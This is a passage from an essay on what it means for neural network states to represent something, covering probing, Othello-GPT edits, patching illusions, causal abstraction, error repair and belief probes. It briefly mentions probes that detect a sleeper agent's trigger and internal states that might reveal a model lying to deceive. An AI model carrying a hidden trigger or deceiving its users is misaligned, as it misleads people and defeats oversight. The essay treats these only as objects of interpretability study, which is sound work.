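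Passing both controls doesn't prove that a network uses the property. In the toy network, applying LEACE to *C* makes exactly the subtraction described above. If the network had a thousand other idle units, removing one random direction would barely affect *h*1, so targeted removal would do more damage than random removal. Given the value of *C* again, a retrained later layer could add 0.8 × *C* back and recover the subject's number perfectly. The network would therefore pass both controls without using *C*. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that returning the labels may make up for the loss of other properties. Their results show that BERT's word prediction depends on information correlated with parts of speech, but that information may not be parts of speech as linguists define them.

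### Editing a board position

The experiments on Othello-GPT changed a property instead of removing it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs already on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as E6, with no board and no rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games could not explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when all games starting with one of them were removed from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

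Probes with a hidden layer could read the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose one disc to change, for example from white to black. They then adjusted the activation *x* in small steps, each of the form

*x* → *x* − α × (gradient of the probe's loss)

where the loss measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit in several successive layers, because later layers also receive information that the first edit has not touched. In one example they show, the network had restored the disc's original colour by the next layer.

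For each altered board, Li and colleagues compared the *n* legal moves with the network's top *n* predicted moves, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, while its unedited predictions averaged 2.68 on the same altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, which used altered boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

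Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same network. Linear probes for whether discs were black or white had never exceeded about 75% accuracy, but they reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Adding the matching direction in every layer was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors on average. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction averaged 0.02 errors.

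Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's board representation does not fully explain its moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. They suggest that it has simpler methods for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, which they take as a sign that the network continues to use it alongside other methods. But the edit forced a new board on every layer, so it shows that the representation can control late moves without showing how much it contributed before the edit.

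Later work partly explains the mechanism. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board, then using it to predict legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven other language models also learn the layout of the board. This adds more to the evidence that internal states covary with the board than to the evidence that models use those states.

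*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues in which an Othello network trained on human championship games did not treat the same board as the same state. It could predict a move after one opening and reject that move after another opening that led to the same position. It also produced mostly invalid games when researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The successful edits on the network trained on random games therefore don't show that every Othello network relies on an internal board.

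### Opening a route that is normally closed

An intervention can produce exactly the expected change by a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. A version of their example needs only one more unit in the toy network. The new unit, *h*3, is 0 for every ordinary sentence, and the score becomes

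*y* = 2 × *h*1 + 4 × *h*3

On ordinary sentences, the network behaves exactly as before. Now a researcher patches the activation along the direction that combines *h*2 and *h*3 equally. The base is "The key to the cabinet" and the source is "The key to the cabinets":

| | *h*1 | *h*2 | *h*3 | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Source | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Base after patching | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

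The patch raises *h*2 and *h*3 by 1 each, so that their sum equals its value in the source, which is 1. The network then chooses a plural verb, as if it had matched the verb to "cabinets". But it doesn't choose a plural verb for either original sentence, and it never uses the nearest noun. The patch moves information from *h*2, which doesn't affect the output, to *h*3, which does but is normally inactive.

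Patching the units separately exposes the illusion. Copying *h*2 alone has no effect, and neither does copying *h*3, which is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in language models when the task was to choose the right name to finish a sentence or to recall facts. They do not reject patching, and give an example of a direction that earlier work on the model's circuits had independently supported.

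Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al.* that the definition of an illusion also rules out explanations that seem sound. They attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute doesn't affect the toy example, but it leaves uncertain how often such cases occur in practice.

Also, no sentence produces the patched activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that common methods often push activations outside their normal range. They distinguish harmless changes, which do not affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. Setting *h*2 to 5 would be harmless, while setting *h*3 to 1 is pernicious. They propose penalising edits that move an activation far from its natural values.

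Harding raises a related worry about early layers, where the strange effects of an unusual activation can build up through the rest of the network. One suggestion is to examine what each later layer would predict, instead of the final output. The impossible Othello boards also provide some reassurance. If unusual activations had merely disrupted the network, it is hard to see why its moves would have been legal on those boards.

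### When any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction has a different weakness, which comes from the mapping between the algorithm and the network. For example, an odd algorithm for choosing verbs could first compute *M*, which is +1 if the two nouns agree in number and −1 if they differ. It would then give the verb the nearest noun's number, *C*, if *M* is +1 and the opposite number if *M* is −1, so the verb's number is *M* × *C*. This is always correct because *M* = *N* × *C*, where *N* is the subject's number, and *C* × *C* is always 1.

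The toy network does not work this way, since it ignores *C*. But a researcher could pair *C* with *h*2 and *M* with the product *h*1 × *h*2. To change *M* while keeping *C* fixed, the researcher would set *h*1 to the new *M* times *h*2. The resulting score is 2 × *M* × *C*, which matches the algorithm's output. Changing *C* while keeping *M* fixed works equally well. The odd algorithm therefore has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

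*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can map any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be as complex as they like. In an experiment, such mappings reached 100% accuracy even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, raise the same concern about claims that a network contains a model of the world. Such a claim is trivial if any function of the activations is allowed, so they require the function to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Requiring a linear mapping would exclude the product *h*1 × *h*2, but it would also exclude information that some networks use and don't encode linearly, as in the modular-arithmetic example. Testing the mapping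 on new sentences wouldn't rule out the odd algorithm, which succeeds on all of them.

Harding's idea of plausible stand-ins suggests a more principled limit. Because the toy network's later stage only multiplies *h*1 by 2, it cannot compute *h*1 × *h*2, so a researcher should not use that product to explain what the stage does. This limit is less helpful for large networks, whose later layers can compute very complicated functions.

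### When nothing happens

A missing effect is easier to misread when a network has spare mechanisms. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a house struck by lightning and set alight by a grease fire at once. Either would have burned the house down, so preventing only one would not have saved it. Similarly, if a network has two copies of the subject's number and either is enough to choose the verb, ablating one may change nothing.

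Yetman points out that researchers can rerun a network on the same input as often as they like, testing a different state each time. But removing either copy alone would leave the verb unchanged, just as removing an idle unit would. Researchers have to remove both copies at once to distinguish them from idle units, and in a large network they may not know which states to remove together. Yetman adds that every science that infers causes from interventions faces such difficulties, including neuroscience when it stimulates or suppresses parts of the brain. That is a good reason not to give up on the method, but it doesn't make a particular null result more informative.

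### How much does a fitting effect add?

Yetman thinks an intervention on a state should change behaviour in a way that fits the content the state is supposed to have. If a state carries information about parts of speech, ablating it should make it harder for the network to identify parts of speech. If the ablation only made it harder to distinguish dogs from horses, the state would not be functioning as a representation of parts of speech.

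An expected effect is stronger evidence when many other effects were possible. A verb can only be singular or plural, so any strong enough push in the right direction will produce the expected change. Changing the dormant unit *h*3 produced it even though the network never used the nearest noun. The test was much harder for the Othello edits, because changing one disc adds some legal moves and removes others, and the network's predictions changed to match almost all of them. A disturbance that merely damaged the network, or pushed it towards one favoured square, would be very unlikely to do this for a thousand different boards.

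The Othello results are therefore good evidence that the network uses the state in a demanding sense. Its later layers depend on the edited state and also turn it into moves roughly as the rules of the game require. Amnesic probing showed less about BERT, mainly that its predictions got worse.

However, the same effect can fit more than one content. Li and colleagues edited discs from black to white, Nanda and colleagues edited them from "mine" to "yours", and both sets of results fitted the descriptions used. In any single position, the two descriptions predict the same new moves. They differ across turns, because adding the "mine" direction makes a disc black when Black is to move and white when White is to move. Interventions at different points in the game can therefore favour "mine" and "yours" over "black" and "white" as descriptions of the direction. Interventions on the toy network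 can't settle the earlier choice between "the subject is plural" and "a plural verb is due", because both predict the same verb for every value of *h*1.

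## When can an internal state be called wrong?

Most philosophers think that a state represents something only if it could also be wrong about that thing. Smoke varies with fire, but smoke from a stage machine just has a different cause and isn't a false report of fire. If nothing could count as an error, calling a state correct would add nothing to a description of what produced it. Harding also cares about error because researchers often want to explain a model's failures. A state that means "the subject is plural" can explain a wrong verb only if the state can occur when the subject is singular.

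### Why covariation leaves no room for error

In the prism-glasses example from Baker and colleagues, the wearer reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are, even though no information is lost, since each position still produces its own distinct state.

The toy network can have an error like the one prism glasses cause. Suppose that *h*1 = −*N* in every sentence. The unit still carries 1 bit of information about the subject's number, and a newly trained probe would read that number perfectly. In terms of covariation, −1 is as good a code for "plural" as +1. The reversal matters only because of the rule *y* = 2 × *h*1, which now makes the network choose the wrong verb every time.

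Baker and colleagues think an internal state can be called wrong only relative to an assumed task or an actual effect on behaviour. For example, people sometimes see faces in electric outlets. If a brain region responds to both faces and outlets, its activity fits "face or outlet" without error, which is the disjunction problem again. If we assume that the region's task is to find other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. Researchers can also start from a particular mistake in behaviour, such as a hand closing on empty air, and look for the internal state that caused it.

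Even then, the fault may lie in later processing rather than in the state. Baker and colleagues also describe "misuse", in which a state carries the right information in a good format but later processing handles it badly, and they say that prism glasses can be seen this way. In the reversed toy network, either changing the sign of *h*1 or changing the rule to *y* = −2 × *h*1 would fix every verb, so the wrong verbs alone don't show whether the unit or the rule is at fault.

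### Harding's test

Harding's third criterion for representation, after Information and Use, is Misrepresentation, which requires that an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property it is said to represent. She regards the three criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have since adopted them for interpretability.

Misrepresenting a property differs from not representing it. If a layer's activations carry no information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the layer doesn't represent the subject's number. Misrepresentation requires that the activations carry this information across the task, but on one input the later layers use the activation as if a singular subject were plural, or a plural subject singular.

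To test for this, Harding defines an intervention called "correct". Let *q* be the true answer about property *Z*, written as probabilities, and let *g* be a probe for *Z*. The intervention changes the activation *h* to *a*(*h*) so that the probe's prediction moves closer to the truth:

*D*(*q* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < *D*(*q* ‖ *g*(*h*))

This must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, and the control condition must hold for all other properties. The activation misrepresents *Z* if and only if the intervention improves the network's output in an expected way, so researchers should apply the intervention to inputs where the network fails.

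The proposed explanation for BERT's rejection of "John danced waltzes across the room" was that BERT mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. The correct probe output would give "noun" a probability of 1. To test the explanation, a researcher would adjust the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leave everything else about the sentence unchanged, and run the remaining layers. If the explanation is right, BERT should now give "grammatical" a higher probability. If that probability doesn't rise, that activation did not cause the rejection.

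In the toy network, suppose that noise flips *h*1 on "The keys to the cabinet":

| | *N* | *h*1 | *y* | Probability of a plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the noise | +1 | −1 | −2 | 12% |
| After correction | +1 | +1 | +2 | 88% |

The correction does not change *h*2, and the output improves as the explanation predicts. If such flips are rare, *h*1 also carries a lot of information about the subject, so the case meets all three criteria.

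A better output doesn't by itself show that an intervention corrected a wrong representation. If *h*1 were set by a coin toss, changing it to match the subject's number would still produce the right verb every time, even though the unit had never carried any information about subjects. Raising the dormant unit *h*3, which adds 4 × *h*3 to the score, from 0 to 1 also fixes the output by changing *y* from −2 to +2, but *h*1 stays wrong. Harding's full test excludes both cases, because no probe could reliably read the subject's number from a coin toss and changing *h*3 doesn't affect any probe's reading of the subject.

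Theories of content also disagree about which causes of error produce misrepresentation. An activation may be wrong because earlier layers malfunction, or because the input is unlike anything in the network's training data. Harding notes that supporters of some teleosemantic theories, such as Karen Neander's, usually deny that an unfavorable environment produces misrepresentation.

### What makes the corrected value correct?

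The test needs a measure of how good an output is, and Harding gets one by stipulating the task. She does this to avoid settling whether language models have contents independently of human interpretation. Her notions of representation and error are therefore both relative to the task.

Repairing *h*1 also doesn't show whether the unit means "the subject is plural" or "a plural verb is due", since we would set it to +1 under either reading.

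In "The key to the cabinets are missing", which has an agreement mistake, *h*1 is −1 and the network gives a plural verb a probability of 12%. If *Z* is the number of the subject, −1 is already the correct value. If *Z* is the number of the next verb and the task is to predict the text, the correct value is +1, and setting *h*1 to +1 raises the probability of a plural verb to 88%. The state therefore misrepresents the number of the coming verb but not that of the subject. Researchers can use the test to check whether the state is wrong about each property they propose, but even a sentence with an agreement mistake doesn't let them use it to choose between those properties.

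One reply is that training supplies the standard, so the researcher doesn't have to stipulate one. Engineers write down the objective that a network must optimise, whereas biologists have to argue about what a frog's brain is for. On a teleosemantic theory, the network's training history could make a state wrong whether or not anyone is studying it.

A language model usually has several such standards, and they can conflict. Suppose developers train a model to predict ordinary text, then fine-tune it to write correct English, and a user asks it to imitate a learner who makes agreement mistakes. After "The key to the cabinets", the verb "are" is right by the standard of pretraining whenever the text continues that way. It is wrong by the standard of fine-tuning, but it may be what the prompt calls for. Harding finds it unclear whether learning from a prompt should count as a source of functions.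 She adds that selection also acts on whole models, since unsuccessful ones soon fall out of use.

Prompts sometimes conflict with earlier training. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites work in which false examples in a prompt overrode a correct internal answer at a critical layer. This change counts as an error if the model is judged on factual accuracy, but as a correction if it is judged on continuing the pattern in the prompt.

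A defender could choose the stage of training that explains why the later layers use the state as they do. For grammatical number, this may well be pretraining. Whether a state is wrong would then not depend on the researcher, but showing that it is wrong would require evidence about the network's history as well as a successful repair.

### Repairing errors in trained networks

The closest real case to the toy network is in *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), a study of subject-verb agreement in a recurrent language model. The test sentences had at least three words between subject and verb. When the model chose the wrong verb form, probes for grammatical number had often failed as early as the subject, before any misleading noun appeared. The researchers therefore paused the model just after the subject, adjusted its activations to move the probes' predictions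 slightly closer to the right number, and ran it on the rest of the sentence.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar. That is three more correct verbs in the 41 original sentences and 18 more in the 369 nonsense ones. In one example, the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003", and an edit made four words before the verb reversed this. The edit's effect had to last until the verb, which makes it better evidence than an edit made just before the output. But Giulianelli and colleagues labelled the activations by the number of the main verb, so their result is also consistent with both contents. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that newer models still struggle with agreement in complex sentences.

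Arithmetic offers more possible answers than singular and plural. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, gave models prompts such as "The result of 12 × 7 is" and trained a probe at each layer to read the correct result. The probes assumed that models encode numbers as combinations of waves, which fitted the activations well. For each number from 0 to 999, the researchers then constructed an activation *e* that the probes would read as that number. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they blended its activation with the one for the right answer:

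*h* → α*h* + (1 − α)*e*

With the best α for each setting, the blend corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. However, in the later layers the blend supplies the answer, so it may have repaired a faulty intermediate result or simply given the model what to output. In the same study, skipping layers that pulled the activations away from the wave pattern improved accuracy in four of six cases without giving the model any answer.

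The strongest repair concerns a fact the model needs on the way to its answer. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three open models on new facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the new facts 97–100% of the time. But when asked for the head of state of the person's country, they often named the old country's head of state or answered "Japan". After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 30% of 213 such questions correctly.

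Shi looked at the activation at the end of phrases like "the country of citizenship of" this person. In one of the models, Qwen2.5, the activation in layer 24 was closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of the questions, even after fine-tuning. To repair it, Shi had the original model read "This is about Japan", recorded its activation at "Japan", and put that in place of the faulty one in a middle layer. The test used questions in the form of sentences to complete:

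| Activation put in place | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None, Qwen2.5 after fine-tuning by various methods | 21–28% |
| New entity, Qwen2.5 | 54–55% |
| New entity, Llama 3 | 35–45% |
| New entity, Qwen3 | 45–51% |
| Old or unrelated entity, all models | At most 20% |

The inserted activation stands for Japan, while the right answer is a person's name. The later layers still have to retrieve that name, so the repair doesn't supply the answer. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one doesn't help, so the improvement doesn't come from just disturbing the activation. Conversely, restoring the old entity can cause errors. Shi developed a training method that makes the activation for the phrase resemble the one for the new entity, and after this training, putting the old entity back cut accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

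The experiment only approximates Harding's test, because replacing a whole activation also replaces any other information it carried. Whether an activation counts as wrong also depends on the standard. The new facts come from a collection of deliberately counterfactual edits, so an activation that was wrong by the standard of fine-tuning often stood for the country that the person really belongs to.

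A repair can also strengthen something that was too weak or add something that was missing. *Back-patching*, which Biran and colleagues introduced in 2024, copies activations from deeper layers into earlier ones and improves answers to multi-step questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) attributes the improvement to stronger recall of the facts needed for later steps. If that is right, back-patching succeeds without correcting any false state. In Shi's experiment, by contrast, the old entity could often be identified in the place where the new one should have been.

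### When the state is right and the answer is wrong

A wrong answer doesn't have to start with a wrong state. Suppose that some later part of the toy network subtracts 4 from the score on certain sentences. On "The keys to the cabinet", this produces the same mistake as a flipped unit:

| Fault | *h*1 | Rule | *y* | *y* after setting *h*1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong state | −1 | 2 × *h*1 | −2 | +2 |
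| Later interference | +1 | 2 × *h*1 − 4 | −2 | −2 |

Setting *h*1 to its proper value repairs the network only in the top row. But raising it further, to *h*1 = 3, would give *y* = +2 in the bottom row as well. This would also raise a typical probe's confidence that the subject is plural from 88% to 99.8%, which is closer to the truth. By a literal reading of Harding's definition, *h*1 would then have misrepresented the subject, although its value was already right. Researchers can avoid this by also requiring that the probes gave the wrong answer before the intervention.

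Several recent studies report errors that resemble the bottom row. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8. Probes could read the correct count almost perfectly from every layer after the input, but a block of units in layer 14 switched the model's leading candidate from 12 to 8. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that this block prevents the correct count from reaching the output.

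The block clearly matters, but removing it never produced the right answer. With the block deleted, the model still answered 8 for ten apples and answered 16 for twelve. In the larger 3B model, which answered 14, replacing the output of a similar block with an average value changed the answer to 11. Separating the words with commas restored the right count in that model. The probe results might also reflect prompt length rather than a count. The lists had 3 to 15 words, so the count rose with the length of the prompt, and a probe could succeed on a state that tracked only length. To show that the model ignores a correct count, researchers would need evidence that its later layers can use that state as a count.

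Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, are more cautious about a similar result. They asked Gemma 2 2B to add three-digit numbers, using a set of questions balanced between right and wrong answers. Probes in the model's late layers could recover the first digit of the true sum more than 90% of the time. Probes could already recover the digits of the two numbers well in layer 5 but could recover the sum only in much later layers, so they weren't simply doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues still think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum. If so, the model contained clues to the right answer without having a state that stood for it.

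*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) examined errors about information given in the prompt. For example, a prompt would set one label to "apple" and another to "banana", with long stretches of filler after each, and then ask for the value of the first label. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the right value near the question raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The probe result is better evidence of an unused state, because restating the value changes the input. The restatement result shows that the model can use the information when it is near the question, but not what went wrong when it was farther away.

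Other errors seem to begin early. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) traced 73 wrong answers from a model that processes sound. In 46 of the 73, the wrong concept took over in the earliest group of layers, and in 85% of them it did so before the output layer. Such errors are better candidates for misrepresentation than the counting errors, though tracing them doesn't show that correcting the early state would fix the answer.

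The reverse also happens. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) reports that the middle layers of some models lean towards a wrong answer, which late layers then correct. A researcher who examines only wrong final answers would miss these states. Correcting the middle-layer states directly might not change the final answer, and Harding's test would then find no misrepresentation. A finer measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, could still show an improvement.

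## Does any interpretability result need the substantial notion?

A researcher who calls an activation wrong seems to be claiming more than that it correlates with something and that the network uses it, since only something with content can be false. The researcher may therefore need the substantial notion of representation, on which a state has a definite content regardless of who interprets it. But a result could need this notion in three different senses.

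The truth of a result depends on the substantial notion if the result would be false unless some internal state had such a content. Its predictions depend on the notion if someone who ignored content would expect different observations. Its explanation depends on the notion if part of the network's behaviour would remain puzzling without reference to content. A notion that is unnecessary in one of these senses can still be useful in another. For example, a physicist could in principle predict a gas's behaviour from the motion of every molecule, without mentioning pressure, but few people would understand the gas better as a result.

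One way to test a result is to restate it using only what an internal state covaries with and what happens when someone changes it. The restatement may use words such as "subject" and "plural", which describe the sentence, but it may not call the state true, false or about anything. For example, "*h*1 represents the number of the subject" becomes "*h*1 is +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, and reversing its sign switches the verb between singular and plural". Anything the restatement leaves out may be what content adds.

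A fair restatement is also as general as the original claim. The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board covers positions that nobody has tested. A restatement limited to the 1,000 boards in an experiment would make fewer predictions, but only because it is narrower.

### Five ordinary results

Most of the methods produce results that are easy to restate:

| Method | Usual description | Restatement |
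|---|---|---|
| Probe used as a detector | The sleeper agent represents the trigger | A direction separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones |
| Attribution | The model represents California before it names the capital | A feature that is active on text about California raises the score for "Sacramento" |
| Steering | The direction represents bliss | The direction is active on stories about bliss, and adding it to an activity raises the model's preference for that activity |
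| Causal abstraction | The network represents the board | Directions match the discs, and changing one changes the predicted moves as the rules require |
| Error repair | The activation wrongly represents the old country | The activation resembles the one for the old country, and replacing it with the one for the new country produces more correct answers |

The first four restatements are true if the originals are, and they support the same predictions. Only the last loses a word that matters, "wrongly", and all that goes with it is the claim that the activation itself was false. The last restatement still mentions correct answers, but correctness now applies to the output, and the questions determine which outputs are correct. Someone who wants to repair the model needs to know which activations lead to bad answers and what to replace them with, and the restatement includes both.

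### Beliefs and lies

Beliefs look like a harder case, because a belief is by nature true or false. Lying looks harder still, because it means saying something you believe is false. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding how belief-like an internal state is: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They are looking for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to choose its output.

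Accuracy means the state should usually be right about things the model probably knows. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models perform so well, and a state that was mostly wrong could not do this. But researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a collection of common facts that contained no negations. Once the collection included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

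Coherence means that the state should treat related sentences consistently. If *b*(A) is the degree of belief that a probe reads for sentence A, then

*b*(not A) = 1 − *b*(A)

should hold at least roughly, and rephrasing a sentence should not change the reading. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. The weakness of this standard is that many things besides belief satisfy it. Take any logically consistent imaginary world, for instance one in which Paris is in Germany, and let *b*(A) be 1 if A is true in that world and 0 if it is false. The equation then holds for every sentence. A state that tracked the facts of this imaginary world would be perfectly coherent.

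Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, researchers could not use the state to learn what a model believes about questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity in current models. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed when the statements contained negations.

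Use means that the state should affect the output as a belief would. Suppose, for example, that someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model starts to recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. Tests like this are harder to design for beliefs than for grammar, because a plural subject calls for a plural verb, while the effect of a belief depends on what else is going on in the model. For example, true beliefs would help an honest model to inform people and a deceptive one to mislead them.

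A state that met all four standards would be easy to describe without attributing content to it. It would be high on true statements and low on false ones, across subjects and phrasings, and lowering it would change the model's advice to match. This description can also distinguish a mistake from a lie. Suppose a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the state is high for that sentence, the model is mistaken, and lowering the state should make it name another city. If the state is low, the model may be lying. If it is trying to deceive, raising the state should make it avoid naming Sydney.

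Herrmann and Levinstein allow content to depend on interpreters. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and what counts as uniform depends on the techniques available. If someone invented a better way to read a state, that state could therefore count as more belief-like without any change to the model.

### Which proposition, and which attitude?

A low reading for "Sydney is the capital" doesn't prove that the model is lying, because a model playing a character who is bad at geography might produce the same statement and the same reading. To tell lying from role-play, researchers would have to know what the model is trying to do.

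Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability should supply this kind of information. Most current methods look for concepts, such as "cat" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Chalmers notes that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", so researchers need to find whole propositions. They also need to find the system's attitude to each proposition, because it matters a lot whether a system believes that banks often refuse loans to some group or has this as a goal. Chalmers proposes the long-term challenge of "thought logging", which means building tools to record all of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities over time.

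Some of this is also easy to restate. Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it should be 70. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes, partly to avoid the question of whether the system has a mind. An experimenter can tell the two states apart, because warming the room raises the reading but not the setting, while raising the setting turns on the heating until the reading matches it. The difference between "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" is harder to restate, because a list of active features leaves it out. A restatement would have to describe how later layers respond to the features in combination.

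Each entry in a thought log, unlike a restatement, has to name a particular proposition. When *h*1 is +1, the entry could be "the subject is plural" or "a plural verb is due". In correct English, both entries lead to the same predictions about the network's verbs, so either would work equally well for someone reading the log to find out what the network will do next.

Anthropic's work on emotions shows that researchers can make and test a broad claim about concepts without claiming anything about propositions. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that each emotion direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 encodes the broad concept of an emotion. To help rule out narrower descriptions, they gave the model a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous. Activations along the emotion directions changed with the dose. The researchers also measured the correlation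 between each direction's activation and the model's preferences among 64 activities. Across 35 directions, these correlations closely tracked the effects of steering on the same preferences (*r* = 0.85).

A restatement can include all of these findings. Saying that a direction encodes a broad concept means that it responds to an emotion in many kinds of text and affects the output in ways that fit that emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the results do not imply that the model feels anything. The directions by themselves also do not track any one person's feelings. Each is active wherever its emotion matters to the text at that point, whether the emotion belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. So although the "afraid" direction is clearly connected with fear, nothing in the evidence shows that it has a complete content that could be false, such as "the user is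 afraid".

### Do models converge on reality?

Some researchers compare models with each other rather than with the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

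To make such a comparison, researchers give a vision model a set of photographs and a language model the captions. For each model, they measure how similar its activations are for every pair of items. If the vision model's activations for photographs of a dog and a wolf are similar, the language model's activations for the two captions may be similar too. The more the two models' similarities agree across all the pairs, the better aligned the models are.

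In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can look better aligned than they are. The first is width, the number of units in a layer. Alignment scores that use the overall geometry of all the items rise with the number of units relative to the number of items, even when the activations are unrelated. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 32-layer models have 1,024, so the best match tends to be higher by chance.

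To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that photographs no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the final score many times. Only 5% of the shuffled scores should exceed the threshold τ. If *s* is the real score and 1 is the highest possible, the corrected score is

max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0 if the threshold is 0.6 or more.

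Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before the correction, a standard score for overall geometry had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they judged that the evidence for this kind of convergence had largely disappeared. They also scored local neighbourhoods by the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, which would be about 1% (10/1,023) for unrelated models. The correlation of these scores with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, on which models increasingly match in which items are neighbours but not in the distances between them. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

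Researchers still disagree about how far the convergence extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models agree on the relations between items both within local neighbourhoods and across the global structure. But convergence weakens at both scales when the test requires distances to match more closely.

Landau and Keren object that no amount of agreement between models would show what their activations represent. Two models may organise dogs and wolves in the same way, but this does not settle whether either has states about dogs, pictures of dogs, or whatever tends to go with the word "dog". They think the results of Gröger and colleagues show that this philosophical worry has practical consequences, because larger models may look aligned merely through accidental correlations. The results support the worry less directly than Landau and Keren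 suggest, because the correction only removes accidental agreement between models, and even a perfectly corrected score would not show what either model's activations were about.

A variant of the toy network makes their main point especially clear. Swap the two hidden units, so that *h*1 = *C* and *h*2 = *N*, but keep the rule *y* = 2 × *h*1. A common way to measure the similarity of two sentences is to multiply the matching units and add the results. For sentences with properties *N*, *C* and *N′*, *C′*, both networks give

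*N* × *N′* + *C* × *C′*

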